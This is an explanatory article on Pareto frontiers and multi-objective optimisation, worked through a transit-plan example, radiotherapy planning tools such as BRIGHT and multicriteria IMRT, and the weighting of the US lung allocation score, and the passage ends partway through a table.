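# Presenting Pareto frontiers to people instead of settling trade-offs inside the system

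## What a Pareto frontier is and who does the weighing

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of decisions with more than one measure of success. A city may want a transit line that is both cheap and fast, and a water authority may want low costs and little damage to nature. Usually no single plan is best on every measure. The plans still worth considering are those that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. They form the Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.

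Computers can help with such decisions in two ways. They can combine the measures into a single score, using weights that set how much each measure counts, and return the plan with the best score. Or they can compute the frontier and leave the choice to people. Physicians who plan radiotherapy, school districts that set start times and planners of hydropower dams have worked with versions of the second approach, and some researchers propose it for advanced AI.

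### Five transit plans

Suppose a city has five transit plans to choose from, and its council cares about a plan's cost, in millions, and its average journey time, in minutes. These are the objectives, the measured quantities that the system tries to minimize (or, in other problems, maximize). Each plan is an option, one complete course of action that the city could adopt.

| Plan | Cost (million) | Average journey (minutes) | Plans that dominate it |
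|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | none |
| B | 120 | 30 | none |
| C | 150 | 26 | none |
| D | 140 | 32 | B, E |
| E | 135 | 29 | none |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it costs 20 million less and its journeys are two minutes shorter. Someone who cares only about cost and journey time has no reason to pick D. If the other four plans are listed in the order A, B, E, C, each costs more than the one before it but has shorter journeys, so no plan dominates any of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other available option dominates, here A, B, E and C.

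Let X be the set of options and f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) the values of the k objectives at option x, with smaller values better. Then x dominates y if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j. The frontier is the set of options in X that no option in X dominates. An objective that should be large, such as ridership, fits this definition once its sign is reversed. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) gives the same definition in different notation. Options on the frontier are also called efficient, noninferior, nondominated or Pareto optimal.

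Dominance removes D and then has nothing more to contribute. It does not rank A against C, because the comparison depends on how much a minute is worth. Scalarisation supplies the missing ranking by combining the objectives into one score. The commonest version is a weighted sum, w₁f₁(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x), in which the weights w₁, …, wₖ set how much each objective counts. With two objectives only the ratio of the weights matters, so the city can minimise

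cost + w × time,

where w is a price: the number of millions it would pay to take one minute off the average journey.

### The plan that no weighted sum selects

The plan with the lowest score wins. A scores 100 + 40w and B scores 120 + 30w, so A wins while w is below 2 and B wins above that. C scores 150 + 26w and overtakes B at w = 7.5. E scores 135 + 29w, so it beats B only when w is above 15 and beats C only when w is below 5. Both can't be true at once, so E never wins, even though no plan dominates it. It comes closest at w = 7.5, where it scores 352.5 and B and C both score 345.

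A chart of cost against time shows why. The midpoint of a straight line from B to C represents a plan costing 135 million with a 28-minute journey, one minute better than E for the same money. The city cannot build half of B and half of C, but E never gets the best weighted sum, just as if it could. Mathematicians call a problem convex if, roughly, such mixtures are always available. Miettinen (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, points out that varying the weights is certain to reach every option on the frontier only in convex problems. Options like E are called "unsupported" in this literature, and *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) characterises them as the frontier points that are not optimal for any weight vector.

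Unsupported points may make up most of the frontier in problems with whole-number decisions, such as whether to build a line, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019).

This matters even to an analyst who does not want to settle the trade-off, because a common way to draw a frontier is to run a weighted sum many times with different weights. If the city's analyst tries every whole-number w from 1 to 20, the runs return A once, a tie between A and B once, B five times, C thirteen times and never E. A finer grid would not help, as de Weck and Willcox warn in lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council would see three plans, believe they were the whole frontier and never learn that 135 million buys a 29-minute journey. Miettinen writes that such a sweep can leave a "completely misleading" impression and that many users of the method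 do not know about the defect.

How much the council loses when the sweep misses E depends on its preferences. If it would pay the same amount for every minute saved, however much it had already spent, E is never its best plan and it loses nothing. But it should choose E if it has 140 million to spend and strongly wants short journeys, or if it cares a lot about getting journeys under half an hour and much less about shortening them further. Miettinen thinks uneven preferences like these are typical. In her view, the importance of an objective tends to vary with the level already reached, so a single weight for the whole problem misdescribes it. She also retells an example in which someone compares three possible spouses on five criteria and gives by far the biggest weight to the most important one, yet the weighted sum picks the candidate who is worst on it.

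Other scalarisations do find E. The constraint method optimises one objective and limits the rest. For example, minimising journey time among plans that cost at most 140 million gives E. This method works for both convex and nonconvex problems, and people find a budget easier to name than a weight. But the limit is rigid, so a council that capped spending at 130 million would get B and would not hear about E, which is 5 million over the cap.

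A second repair is named after the mathematician Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff). It measures how far each plan falls short of the best value of every objective, here 100 million and 26 minutes, then multiplies each shortfall by a weight and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 1 on each million and 10 on each minute, the largest weighted shortfall is 35 for E, 40 for B and 50 for C, so the method picks E. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) describes the constraint and Tchebycheff methods as the usual tools for finding every point on a frontier, since weighted sums cannot in general find them all.

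### When people state their preferences

A person or body, called the decision-maker, still has to choose among A, B, C and E. Researchers classify methods by when the decision-maker states their preferences. In weigh-first methods (*a priori* in the literature), this happens before the computation, and in weigh-after methods (*a posteriori*), it happens afterwards. Interactive methods alternate between the two steps. The weighted sum can be used either way. It is a weigh-first method if the council fixes w and the computer returns one plan, and a weigh-after method if the analyst runs it with many values of w and brings back the results.

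Weighing first takes little computation, since one run yields one answer. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that preferences belong inside the optimisation from the start, because only the options that fit what stakeholders want bear on the decision and computing the others wastes effort. The argument is good when people know what they want, but often they don't, because they haven't seen what is possible. A council might say that saving a minute is worth 10 million to it. The computer would return C, and the council would have committed itself to 150 million without learning that B was 30 million cheaper and only four minutes slower. If it had known, it might have put a different value on a minute.

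Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, report that analysts in wildlife conservation often convert every objective into money, but that the money value of a species can vary as much as tenfold with the valuation method. They also object that weighing the objectives first limits the decision-maker to defining the problem, after which scientists prescribe a solution.

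The argument for weighing objectives after seeing the frontier is that people choose better once they have an overview of the options. Sometimes the overview also resolves the dispute. *Experiences in multiobjective planning and management of water resources systems* (Shamir, 1983) recounts how Seattle analysed its use of the Cedar River because water supply and fish spawning seemed to be in conflict. The trade-off curves showed a way of operating the river that was nearly the best possible for both. Agreeing on weights in advance would not have shown the two sides how little their aims conflicted.

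However, computing many options takes time, and comparing them takes work. Two objectives fit on a chart, but with more, charts get harder to read and the frontier tends to grow. Dujardin and Chadès would not try to compute the whole frontier when there are more than three objectives. Another response is to cut the frontier down to a short list. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) calls this "pruning" and treats it as a distinct approach. Pruning leaves the decision-maker fewer options to compare, but it also means that part of the choice is made before they see the options. If the analyst may show the council only three of the four transit plans, the rule for dropping one determines whether the council ever hears of E.

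Even when a system computes a frontier, an algorithm rather than a person may choose the point on it. In *Optimization on Pareto sets*, Roy, So and Ma (2023) study a procedure in which an algorithm minimises one further function, the preference function, over the options on the frontier. In machine learning, that function is often the error on some general dataset.

Interactive methods are meant to give decision-makers an overview of the options without showing them too many at once. In the reference point method that Dujardin and Chadès recommend, the decision-maker names a desired value for each objective, and the computer returns the option that comes closest. The closest option is the one whose worst shortfall is smallest, after each shortfall has been divided by the range of its objective (in the example, 50 million and 14 minutes). Suppose the council asks for 120 million and 28 minutes,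 which no plan achieves. B meets the cost target and misses the time target by two minutes, or 0.14 of the range, while E misses the cost target by 15 million, or 0.3 of the range, so the computer returns B. The council finds 30 minutes too slow and says that it could go to 140 million. Now E misses by only one minute, B by two minutes and C by 10 million, so the computer returns E. No weighted sum would have selected E, and the council has also learned that it can't get 28 minutes for 140 million.

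According to Miettinen and colleagues, the main advantage of interactive methods is this kind of learning. Decision-makers learn how the objectives affect one another and what they themselves prefer, and they may change their minds. The computer also needs to calculate only the options that interest them. The drawback is the wait between rounds. In *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization*, Hartikainen and Ojalehto (2018) describe the design of a wastewater plant with five objectives, including nitrogen in the outflow and power consumption. One simulation took about 11 seconds and each round needed some 200 of them, so the decision-maker waited more than half an hour for each answer. To avoid this wait, they computed a set of frontier options in advance, interpolated between them, and let the decision-maker explore this faster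 approximation.

Some methods pick a compromise near the middle of the frontier without anyone stating a preference. One such method picks the option closest to the best value of every objective at once, which is B in the transit example if each objective is scaled by its range. These are usually called "no-preference methods", but Miettinen concedes that the name is open to question because accepting such a rule already amounts to a preference. The decision-maker also need not be human, so people do the weighing in a weigh-after procedure only if someone gives them that role. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), agents built on language models supply the preferences about running outpatient clinics and emergency departments by rating the criteria or choosing between configurations.

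### Where the division of labour came from

The theory of the frontier is older than the idea of presenting it to people. Miettinen traces its foundations to the economists Francis Edgeworth (1881) and Pareto (1896 and 1906) and to two 1951 works, one by Tjalling Koopmans and one by Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who stated mathematical conditions for optimality with several objectives. Finding the whole set of Pareto-optimal options is sometimes called vector optimisation. That can be enough for a mathematician, but a government that has to build one dam must also choose among the options. American water planning was among the first fields where this mattered.

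For a long time, water planners mainly pursued economic efficiency, which they judged by benefit-cost analysis. *Socio-Economic Considerations in Water Resources Planning* (Biswas, 1973) describes how they added other aims, first the redistribution of income between regions, then environmental quality and social well-being. A 1970 water bill made the change official. In an oral history from the US Army Corps of Engineers, an interviewer recalls that Congress then directed the federal Water Resources Council to draw up planning principles under four headings: national economic development, environmental quality, social well-being and regional development. He wondered whether the law had been influenced by the Harvard Water Program, a research group that had published *Design of Water-Resource Systems* (Maass, 1962). The magazine *Resources* reported that in 1970 test teams from federal agencies,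 universities and a consulting firm also tried the multiple-objective approach on ten projects, and that a government task force judged it practical.

Planners now needed to know which mathematical techniques suited them. In *A review and evaluation of multiobjective programing techniques*, Cohon and Marks (1975) judged techniques by their computational efficiency, how explicit they make the trade-offs, and how much information they generate for the decision. A technique that returned a single optimal dam and hid the trade-offs would have scored badly on the last two criteria, which concern what the decision-maker gets to see. Cohon and Marks divided the field into techniques that generate the frontier, techniques that rely on preferences stated beforehand, and techniques in which preferences take shape step by step. These correspond to the weigh-after, weigh-first and interactive methods.

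Many later writers take their classification from Kaisa Miettinen's 1999 book *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, which adds the no-preference methods as a fourth class. Miettinen and colleagues credit the scheme to a 1979 survey by Ching-Lai Hwang and Abu Masud. The scheme comes with a firm division of roles. The decision-maker is an expert on the problem, such as a water manager or an engineer, who need not know any mathematics of optimisation. The analyst does the modelling and computing and helps the decision-maker interpret the results. Miettinen allows that the analyst may be "a person or a computer program".

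### What people decide before any frontier exists

A good deal of weighing happens before the analyst computes anything, even though in theory the analyst only computes and leaves the weighing to the decision-maker. Somebody has to decide which objectives to include, how to measure each one, which constraints to impose, which options count as possible and which model to use to predict the outcomes. The water projects that Shamir describes include examples of almost all of these choices.

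Choosing and wording the objectives was one of the main parts of the work on a water supply plan for the Dutch province of South Holland, with 3 million people in 150 municipalities. The planners settled on six: cost, water quality, public health, reliability of supply, damage to nature and energy use. Measuring them took further judgments. "Water quality" was a weighted sum of twelve quality parameters. "Damage to nature" was the area affected by each project, multiplied by an index of influence and by a value per unit of area that came from a national survey. The trade-off curve between cost and damage to nature ran from 0.97 guilders per cubic metre, with 510 weighted hectares of extra damage, to 1.58 guilders, with 584 weighted hectares less damage than before. The curve left the choice between those two ends open, but the weights used to calculate the hectares were fixed before it was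 drawn.

Constraints can settle a trade-off too. The Cedar River model had three objectives (water supply, fish and hydropower) and included navigation, flood control and the needs of the locks downstream as requirements. A requirement has no trade-off curve, so nobody could see from the results how many more fish a slightly looser navigation rule would have allowed. In the transit example, a budget ceiling of 130 million would have removed C, D and E before the council met.

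People choose the options as well as the objectives. Somebody drew up the five transit plans, and may have missed a sixth that beats B on both cost and journey time. Plan D is ruled out only while cost and journey time are the sole objectives. If D spared a neighbourhood that the other plans demolish, adding that as a third objective would put D on the frontier.

The frontier also depends on the model that predicts what each option will do. Seattle's planners could not proceed until they had an acceptable model of how the river's flow affects the number of spawning fish. In South Holland, the optimisation used a simplified model of the water system, and Shamir cautions that its solutions, though efficient in the model, may therefore have been inaccurate. Even a small error can change the frontier. If the model predicted one more minute for plan E, E would match B's 30 minutes at a higher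 cost, so B would dominate it and E would no longer be on the frontier.

Miettinen writes that a rational decision-maker's final choice lies on the frontier "if the problem is correctly specified". Everything in the list above is part of specifying the problem.

How much the design achieves depends on whether it confines human judgment to a final choice or people go on judging at every stage, with the frontier as one input among several. It also depends on whether the design still works when the objectives are many, missing or unclear. Radiotherapy, donor lungs, school timetables, dams, energy systems, language models and plans for advanced AI each test both questions under different conditions.

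Who does the weighing matters especially to AI safety researchers, because some of them consider models of what people value dangerous, and a system that leaves the weighing to people might not need one. This is most plausible when people weigh the trade-offs after the system has computed the options, since a system that takes in preferences while it computes has to build what Miettinen calls a "more or less explicit preference model".

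## Radiotherapy: a physician picks one patient's plan

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with radiation, but the radiation also damages the healthy tissue it passes through. The prostate, for example, lies next to the bladder and the rectum, so a physician who wants to give the whole prostate the full dose usually has to accept a higher dose to those organs. Protecting them completely would leave part of the tumour undertreated.

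In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), a machine sends beams into the body from several directions and varies the intensity across each beam. There are too many intensities to set by hand, so a computer optimises them. Traditionally a planner, usually a dosimetrist or medical physicist, gave each clinical goal a weight, ran the optimisation and looked at the resulting plan. If the rectum was getting too much radiation, the planner changed the weights and tried again. According to *Three IMRT advanced planning tools*, the results of this trial and error depend heavily on the planner's skill and experience, and plan quality often varies widely between institutions.

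The physician might also have chosen a different compromise from the planner's. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, point out that physicians often first see the dose when they have to approve the plan. By then the planner may have settled many trade-offs with little or no input from them. Many physicians approve a plan if it meets the prescribed limits and may never learn that another compromise would have suited the patient better.

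### From a few dozen plans to one

Multicriteria planning leaves these trade-offs to whoever explores the frontier. In the version that Müller and colleagues tested at Massachusetts General Hospital, a planner first chooses the beam directions and sets up constraints and objectives from a template for the type of tumour. One constraint in the prostate template keeps the dose to the target within 15 percent of the prescription. The template leaves about nine objectives to be traded off, such as how steeply the dose falls towards the rectum. Each run of the software then optimises a different weighted sum of the objectives and yields one plan on the frontier. The software needs at least n + 1 plans for n objectives. The study used about 4n, or some 36 plans for nine objectives.

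Thirty-six plans leave large gaps, which the software fills by mixing the plans. *3D conformal planning using low segment multi-criteria IMRT optimization* (2014) explains that this works because averaging the beam intensities of two plans also averages their doses. If one plan delivers 40 gray (Gy, the unit of dose) to a spot in the rectum and another delivers 50, an equal mixture delivers 45. Planners can mix these plans, unlike the transit plans, so weighted sums can reach the whole frontier if the formulas for scoring the dose are convex.

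The physician now gets a screen with one slider per objective. As the physician moves the rectum's slider to improve its score, the picture of the dose updates in real time, showing the effect on the target and the bladder. After one such move, a physician in the study said it "was a good deal". This is a weigh-after method, but people learn about the trade-offs by moving the sliders, much as they would with an interactive method.

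Finally, the software has to convert the chosen plan into leaf positions for the machine's multileaf collimator, a set of metal leaves that slide in and out of each beam to shape it. A sequence of leaf positions can only approximate the ideal intensities, so the delivered dose may differ from the one the physician chose. Müller and colleagues reduced this difference with research software in which physicians navigate among plans that already consist of leaf positions. Engberg, Eriksson and Forsgren (2018), in *Increased accuracy of planning tools for optimization of dynamic multileaf collimator delivery*, instead built the limits of the leaves into the objective functions, so that the frontier accounts for them.

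### Faster planning, and who should move the sliders

*Improved planning time and plan quality through multicriteria optimization for intensity-modulated radiotherapy* (Craft, Hong and colleagues, 2011) compared this approach with standard planning for ten patients, five with glioblastoma (a brain cancer) and five with pancreatic cancer. Average planning time fell from 135 minutes to 12. The physicians' time rose from 4.8 minutes to 8.6, as one would expect when they make decisions that planners used to make. In a blinded comparison, the physicians judged the multicriteria plan superior in all ten cases.

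The frontier may not account for all of this. The two sets of plans came from different companies' software. Planners using the standard system chose their own beam angles and objectives, while the multicriteria plans followed a template with seven evenly spaced beams, so some of the time saved may be due to the template. RaySearch's *Multi-criteria optimization in RayStation* also acknowledges that the company developed the module in close collaboration with the hospital. An earlier conference abstract, Craft (2010), in *New Directions and Clinical Applications of Multicriteria Optimization*, reports a slightly weaker result, with physicians "almost always" preferring the multicriteria dose and otherwise considering it neither better nor worse.

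Other comparisons also favor multicriteria planning. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two physicians who did not know which plan was which rated all nine multicriteria plans above the plans the clinic had approved. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, found that novices could use the method to make good plans even for head and neck cancer, which is hard to plan. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports that for stomach cancer the method cut active planning time from 91 minutes to 37, but made the dose within the target slightly less even.

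Müller and colleagues tested whether the physician has to be the one who navigates the frontier. Dosimetrists had already used multicriteria software to make treatment plans for 12 brain tumour patients and 10 prostate patients, and physicians then navigated to their own plans for the same patients. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was theirs. For the brain tumour patients, they preferred their own plan in three cases and the dosimetrist's in six, with no preference in three. For the prostate patients, they preferred their own plan in two cases and the dosimetrist's in six, with no preference in two. The differences were not statistically significant, and the physicians considered every plan acceptable. Müller and colleagues think the dosimetrists did well because they were experienced and had good working relationships with the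 physicians. If so, a skilled intermediary who knows the decision-maker's preferences can use a frontier about as well as the decision-maker can.

### Eleven aims in two scores

Nine or more sliders are hard to manage. BRIGHT, a system that Amsterdam UMC and the Dutch research institute CWI developed for prostate brachytherapy, reduces the choice to two objectives. Brachytherapy delivers radiation from inside the body. A small radioactive source travels through catheters in the prostate and stops at a series of positions, and a longer stop delivers more dose nearby. A plan specifies how long the source stops at each position.

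The Amsterdam protocol has eleven aims. Three concern coverage, meaning that the target gets enough dose, and eight concern sparing, meaning that healthy tissue doesn't get too much. Barten, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Towards artificial intelligence-based automated treatment planning in clinical practice*, explain how BRIGHT scores a plan on each group by the aim that it meets worst:

coverage score = smallest value of (achieved − aim) among the three coverage aims

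sparing score = smallest value of (aim − achieved) among the eight sparing aims

A positive score means that the plan meets every aim in the group. The team also uses a normalised score, which divides each sparing margin by its aim so that different measures can be compared. The plan that the first patient in their study received is an example. The margins in the last column are calculated from the published doses.

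| Sparing aim | Limit | Achieved | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prostate above 150% of the dose | 40% | 39.3% | 0.018 |
| Share of prostate above 200% of the dose | 15% | 14.5% | 0.033 |
| Bladder, most exposed 1 cm³ | 13 Gy | 12.7 Gy | 0.023 |
| Bladder, most exposed 2 cm³ | 12 Gy | 11.7 Gy | 0.025 |
| Rectum, most exposed 1 cm³ | 11 Gy | 10.6 Gy | 0.036 |
| Rectum, most exposed 2 cm³ | 9.5 Gy | 9.3 Gy | 0.021 |
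| Urethra, most exposed 30% | 16.5 Gy | 16.2 Gy | 0.018 |
| Urethra, most exposed 0.1 cm³ | 18 Gy | 17.8 Gy | 0.011 |

The plan's sparing score is 0.011, which comes from the last row. Reducing the dose to the rectum by another gray would barely change the score, because BRIGHT gives only a tiny weight to aims other than the worst-met one.

Like the Chebyshev method, this rule involves weights. Dividing by the limits makes one gray to the most exposed 2 cm³ of the rectum count for 0.105 and one gray to the most exposed 0.1 cm³ of the urethra count for 0.056, so a gray to the rectum counts almost twice as much. The worst-case rule adds another judgment, that excellent protection of the bladder cannot make up for poor protection of the urethra. Because all the organs share one score, a physician who would accept more dose to the bladder to protect the rectum can't look for that trade-off on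 the frontier. BRIGHT fixes the weighting within each group beforehand and leaves the trade-off between the groups to the physician.

This is acceptable because the main conflict in the protocol is between covering the target with radiation and sparing nearby organs, and two scores can be plotted as one curve. *Bi‐objective optimization of catheter positions for high‐dose‐rate prostate brachytherapy* suggests that a physician can then pick a point on the curve using information such as the patient's age and previous treatments.

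BRIGHT finds the curve with an evolutionary algorithm instead of weighted sums. The algorithm keeps a population of plans, selects the better ones and varies them to make new ones. A run produces up to 1,000 plans. Most automated planners replace protocol aims such as "at least 95 percent of the prostate gets the full dose" with smoother formulas because the aims are not convex, but BRIGHT optimises the aims themselves.

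### Fourteen patients in Amsterdam

The first evidence came from a retrospective study of 18 patients, which Barten and colleagues summarise. Observers who did not know where the plans came from preferred those from BRIGHT's algorithm to the clinical plan in 98 percent of cases. But the observers picked the best of five preselected plans, which they could not adjust, and no patient was waiting for treatment.

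Between March 2020 and October 2021, the Amsterdam team used BRIGHT to treat 14 patients. For each patient, the curve included plans that met all eleven aims. The radiation oncologist moved along the curve with a technologist and a physicist and chose a few plans to inspect in the hospital's regular planning software. They chose five plans for each of the first three patients, then switched to three because the team decided that the extra two added nothing to the comparison.

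The team continued to exercise judgment after choosing a plan, adjusting it by hand in 13 of the 14 cases. In nine, the changes were small, for example shortening a long stop that would have created a hot spot. In the other four, they were large enough that the final plan missed some of the protocol's aims. One of these patients had previously had radiation to the rectum, so the physicians wanted to spare it far more than the protocol required, and they lowered the prescription from 15 Gy to 13. In two others, the catheters were badly placed for reaching the base of the seminal vesicles. The tumour had not invaded the vesicles, so the physicians accepted a low dose there rather than overdose the tissue around them. In the fourth case, someone had reconstructed a catheter incorrectly, and there was no time to run BRIGHT again after correcting it.

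Six of the final plans were no longer on the curve, meaning that the physicians had made them worse by the two scores. The physicians still thought these plans were better for the patients, because they knew things that the eleven aims did not cover. For example, tumour location influenced eight cases, although the protocol had no aim for it.

The study doesn't show that BRIGHT saves time. Planning with BRIGHT took a median of 42 minutes, with 16 spent optimising and selecting plans and 26 spent moving files between programs and adjusting plans by hand. Five earlier manual planning sessions at the clinic took a median of 33 minutes, though that figure excludes approval and quality checks. Barten and colleagues expect better software integration to cut the total towards 16 minutes, but that would also require eliminating most of the manual adjustment.

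### A third objective for cervical cancer

The missing aims caused more serious trouble when the developers extended BRIGHT to cervical cancer. Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *The versatility of evolutionary intelligent tri‐objective treatment planning for cervical cancer brachytherapy*, report that the two-objective version produced plans that surpassed every aim in EMBRACE-II, the international protocol, but clinicians still found them unacceptable because the dose had the wrong shape. Clinicians and developers worked out additional aims over several rounds of feedback and put them into a third objective, again scored mainly by the worst-met aim. Because this objective is separate, a physician can see whether a plan meets the international protocol and how far it also satisfies the additional aims, which each clinic can change.

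Adding a third objective enlarges the frontier, but many of the extra plans are useless because they give up a lot on one objective for a tiny gain on another. The developers therefore loosened the definition of dominance. A plan drops out if another plan beats it on at least one objective and is no more than a small tolerance worse on the rest. They set the tolerances by experiment, at 0.002 for coverage and sparing and 0.01 for the additional aims, and in doing so decided which small gains were not worth showing to the physician. The remaining plans lie almost along a line, so a physician can scroll through them in order.

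In 88.9 percent of 81 cases that the team had studied earlier, BRIGHT's set contained at least one plan that met all the EMBRACE-II aims. The plans that the clinic had used met them in 47.2 percent. Better plans therefore existed by the protocol's standard, but that standard had already proved insufficient. The direct test of acceptability covered only six patients. A team of two oncologists, a physicist and a technologist looked at four versions of the third objective, and with three of them found at least one acceptable plan for every patient.

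### Ranking the aims once, or copying past plans

A clinic can also automate planning without showing anyone a frontier. Erasmus-iCycle, from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, follows a "wish-list" that the clinic draws up in advance for each type of tumour. *Fully automated VMAT treatment planning for advanced-stage NSCLC patients* describes the list as a set of constraints that no plan may violate and objectives in order of priority, generally with adequate dose to the target at the top. The software returns a single plan, which is also on the frontier. The clinic weighs the objectives once for all patients with that type of tumour, whereas with BRIGHT a physician picks a point on the frontier for each patient. *Enhancing Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE* lists as an advantage that the plans follow the clinic's priorities, and as a limitation that other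 software must still convert them into deliverable plans.

In *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation*, a prospective study of 20 patients with head and neck cancer, clinicians selected the automatic plan for treatment in 97 percent of cases. The automatic plans lowered the average dose to the mouth by 2.8 Gy and improved coverage of the target in 15 patients.

Another approach predicts a good plan from past ones. Varian's RapidPlan learns from a clinic's earlier cases what dose is achievable for a given anatomy. Physics World's *Automated radiotherapy planning benefits clinicians and patients* (2019) describes a comparison in which reviewers preferred RapidPlan's plan or had no preference in 18 of 20 cases. Its plans spared the rectum more but gave the bladder a higher maximum dose. When one service adopted the tool, average planning time for prostate cancer fell from 391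 minutes to 44, according to *Rolling out RapidPlan*. But a model built from old plans tends to reproduce their trade-offs, whether or not anyone would still choose them.

These studies compare each method only with manual planning, so the 98 percent for BRIGHT's algorithm and the 97 percent for the wish-list show that both beat manual planning, but not which is better. The evidence against fixed weights is firmer. In an abstract in *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO), four preset weightings produced 40 plans, none of which satisfied all the clinical constraints. A frontier of 755 plans included six that did, but someone would have to filter out the other 749 before a physician used it.

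Physicians disagree about which plan is best, which is part of the reason a frontier can be worth their time. If they all wanted the same thing for every patient, a clinic could write it down once and a wish-list would be enough. When a second physician compared the ten pairs of prostate plans in Müller's study, the result changed from 6–2 in favor of the dosimetrists' plans to 5–3 in favor of the physician's. In *Clinical validation of a graphical method for radiation therapy plan quality assessment*, three oncologists rated plans as good, admissible with minor deviations or not admissible, and one plan received all three ratings. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* adds that choices on the frontier vary with the physician's experience and that navigation is demanding for beginners.

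This variation is a reason to let physicians choose, but also a reason to fix the ranking in advance. Some of it reflects knowledge about the patient that a fixed ranking would ignore. In one of Müller's brain cases, the physician gave up a hard limit on the brainstem dose to cover the tumour better, whereas a wish-list would have enforced the limit. But some of the variation has little to do with the patient. Müller and colleagues suggest that a physician who has recently seen a certain side effect may judge plans differently, and a fixed ranking would protect patients from that. They favour starting from a plan based on past cases, which the physician then adjusts with a few sliders.

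*The impact of bone marrow sparing on organs at risk dose* uses Erasmus-iCycle to trace a frontier between the doses to the rectum, the bladder and the pelvic bones. A clinic could use such a frontier to decide how high to rank bone marrow on its wish-list.

### What makes this an easy case, and what dose leaves out

Radiotherapy suits the frontier design unusually well. Software can calculate the dose in minutes, before treatment, and a protocol already specifies which measures matter. One trained person has the authority to choose and knows the patient's history. The same kind of decision recurs often, so clinics can improve their templates and physicians can practise. In Müller's study, the average time to navigate to a prostate plan fell from 13 minutes for the first five patients to 7 for the last five.

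The dose measures show how much of an organ gets a certain dose, but not where in the organ it falls. Barten and colleagues warn that two neighbouring plans on BRIGHT's curve can distribute the dose very differently. Similarly, using a slider to remove a hot spot may also lower the dose somewhere the physician wanted it. Developers can add measures for some of this, and Barten and colleagues propose aims for hot spots and for the visible tumour. But a new measure may rest on little evidence. Clinicians treating cervical cancer often want a pear-shaped dose because it has been used successfully for decades. Dickhoff and colleagues included versions of BRIGHT that aim for this shape, but they note that no clinical study has explicitly proved it superior.

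Dose is also a proxy for what patients care about, which is surviving the cancer and avoiding lasting harm to the bladder or bowel. The studies by Craft, Müller and Barten measured dose, planning time and clinicians' preferences, not survival or side effects. The physician chose for the patient, who might have ranked those harms differently.

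## Donor lungs in the United States: a committee sets the weights

A physician's choice of radiotherapy plan concerns one patient. Donor lungs are scarce, so giving them to one patient means denying them to another on the waiting list. In the United States, a formula ranks the candidates each time a donor's lungs become available. In 2021 a committee used trade-off curves to help choose the formula's weights.

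The committee belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs. The committee's members are volunteers from the clinical and patient communities, and their proposals go to the network's Board of Directors. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, ran the network and supplied the staff. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network.

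### From circles to a score

The old rules sorted candidates into categories. A donor's lungs went first to people within 250 nautical miles, and candidates with the donor's blood type generally came before those with a different but compatible type. Medical need decided the order only within a category. A candidate 248 miles away therefore came before a much sicker one 252 miles away (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*).

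In 2018 UNOS decided to replace such categories with a single score for each candidate, an approach it calls continuous distribution. Lungs came first. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

Each r is a rating between 0 and 1 on one attribute of the candidate, and each weight w is the number of points a rating of 1 earns. The weights add up to 100. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) lists the six attributes: medical urgency (how long the candidate would live without a transplant), expected survival after a transplant, candidate biology (how hard it is to find a compatible donor), being a child, having been a living organ donor, and placement efficiency (how near the candidate's hospital is to the donor's).

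Someone has to choose a weight and a rating scale for every attribute. The weight sets the maximum number of points, and the rating scale determines how many of those points a fact such as blood type O or a distance of 300 miles earns. The curves helped the committee with the weights, but the worst mistake involved a rating scale.

### What 196 people thought the weights should be

In the summer of 2020, the network asked the public and the transplant community to help set priorities. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part. Of these, 44 percent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 percent were patients or family members. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise.

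The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons. For each of the 15 pairs of the six attributes, participants said which attribute should count more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone gives urgency a 2 over being a child, being a child a 3 over placement efficiency, and urgency a 6 over placement efficiency. These answers are consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6, and they give weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the last answer were 4, no set of weights would fit all three answers exactly, and the method would return the best compromise, about 56, 32 and 12 percent.

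For comparison, a research firm used records of past matches to estimate the weights implicit in the old system. The table gives all these figures in percent, along with the weights the committee eventually adopted.

| Attribute | Implicit in old system | Committee's answers | Participants' answers | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
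| Candidate biology | 5 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Being a child | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
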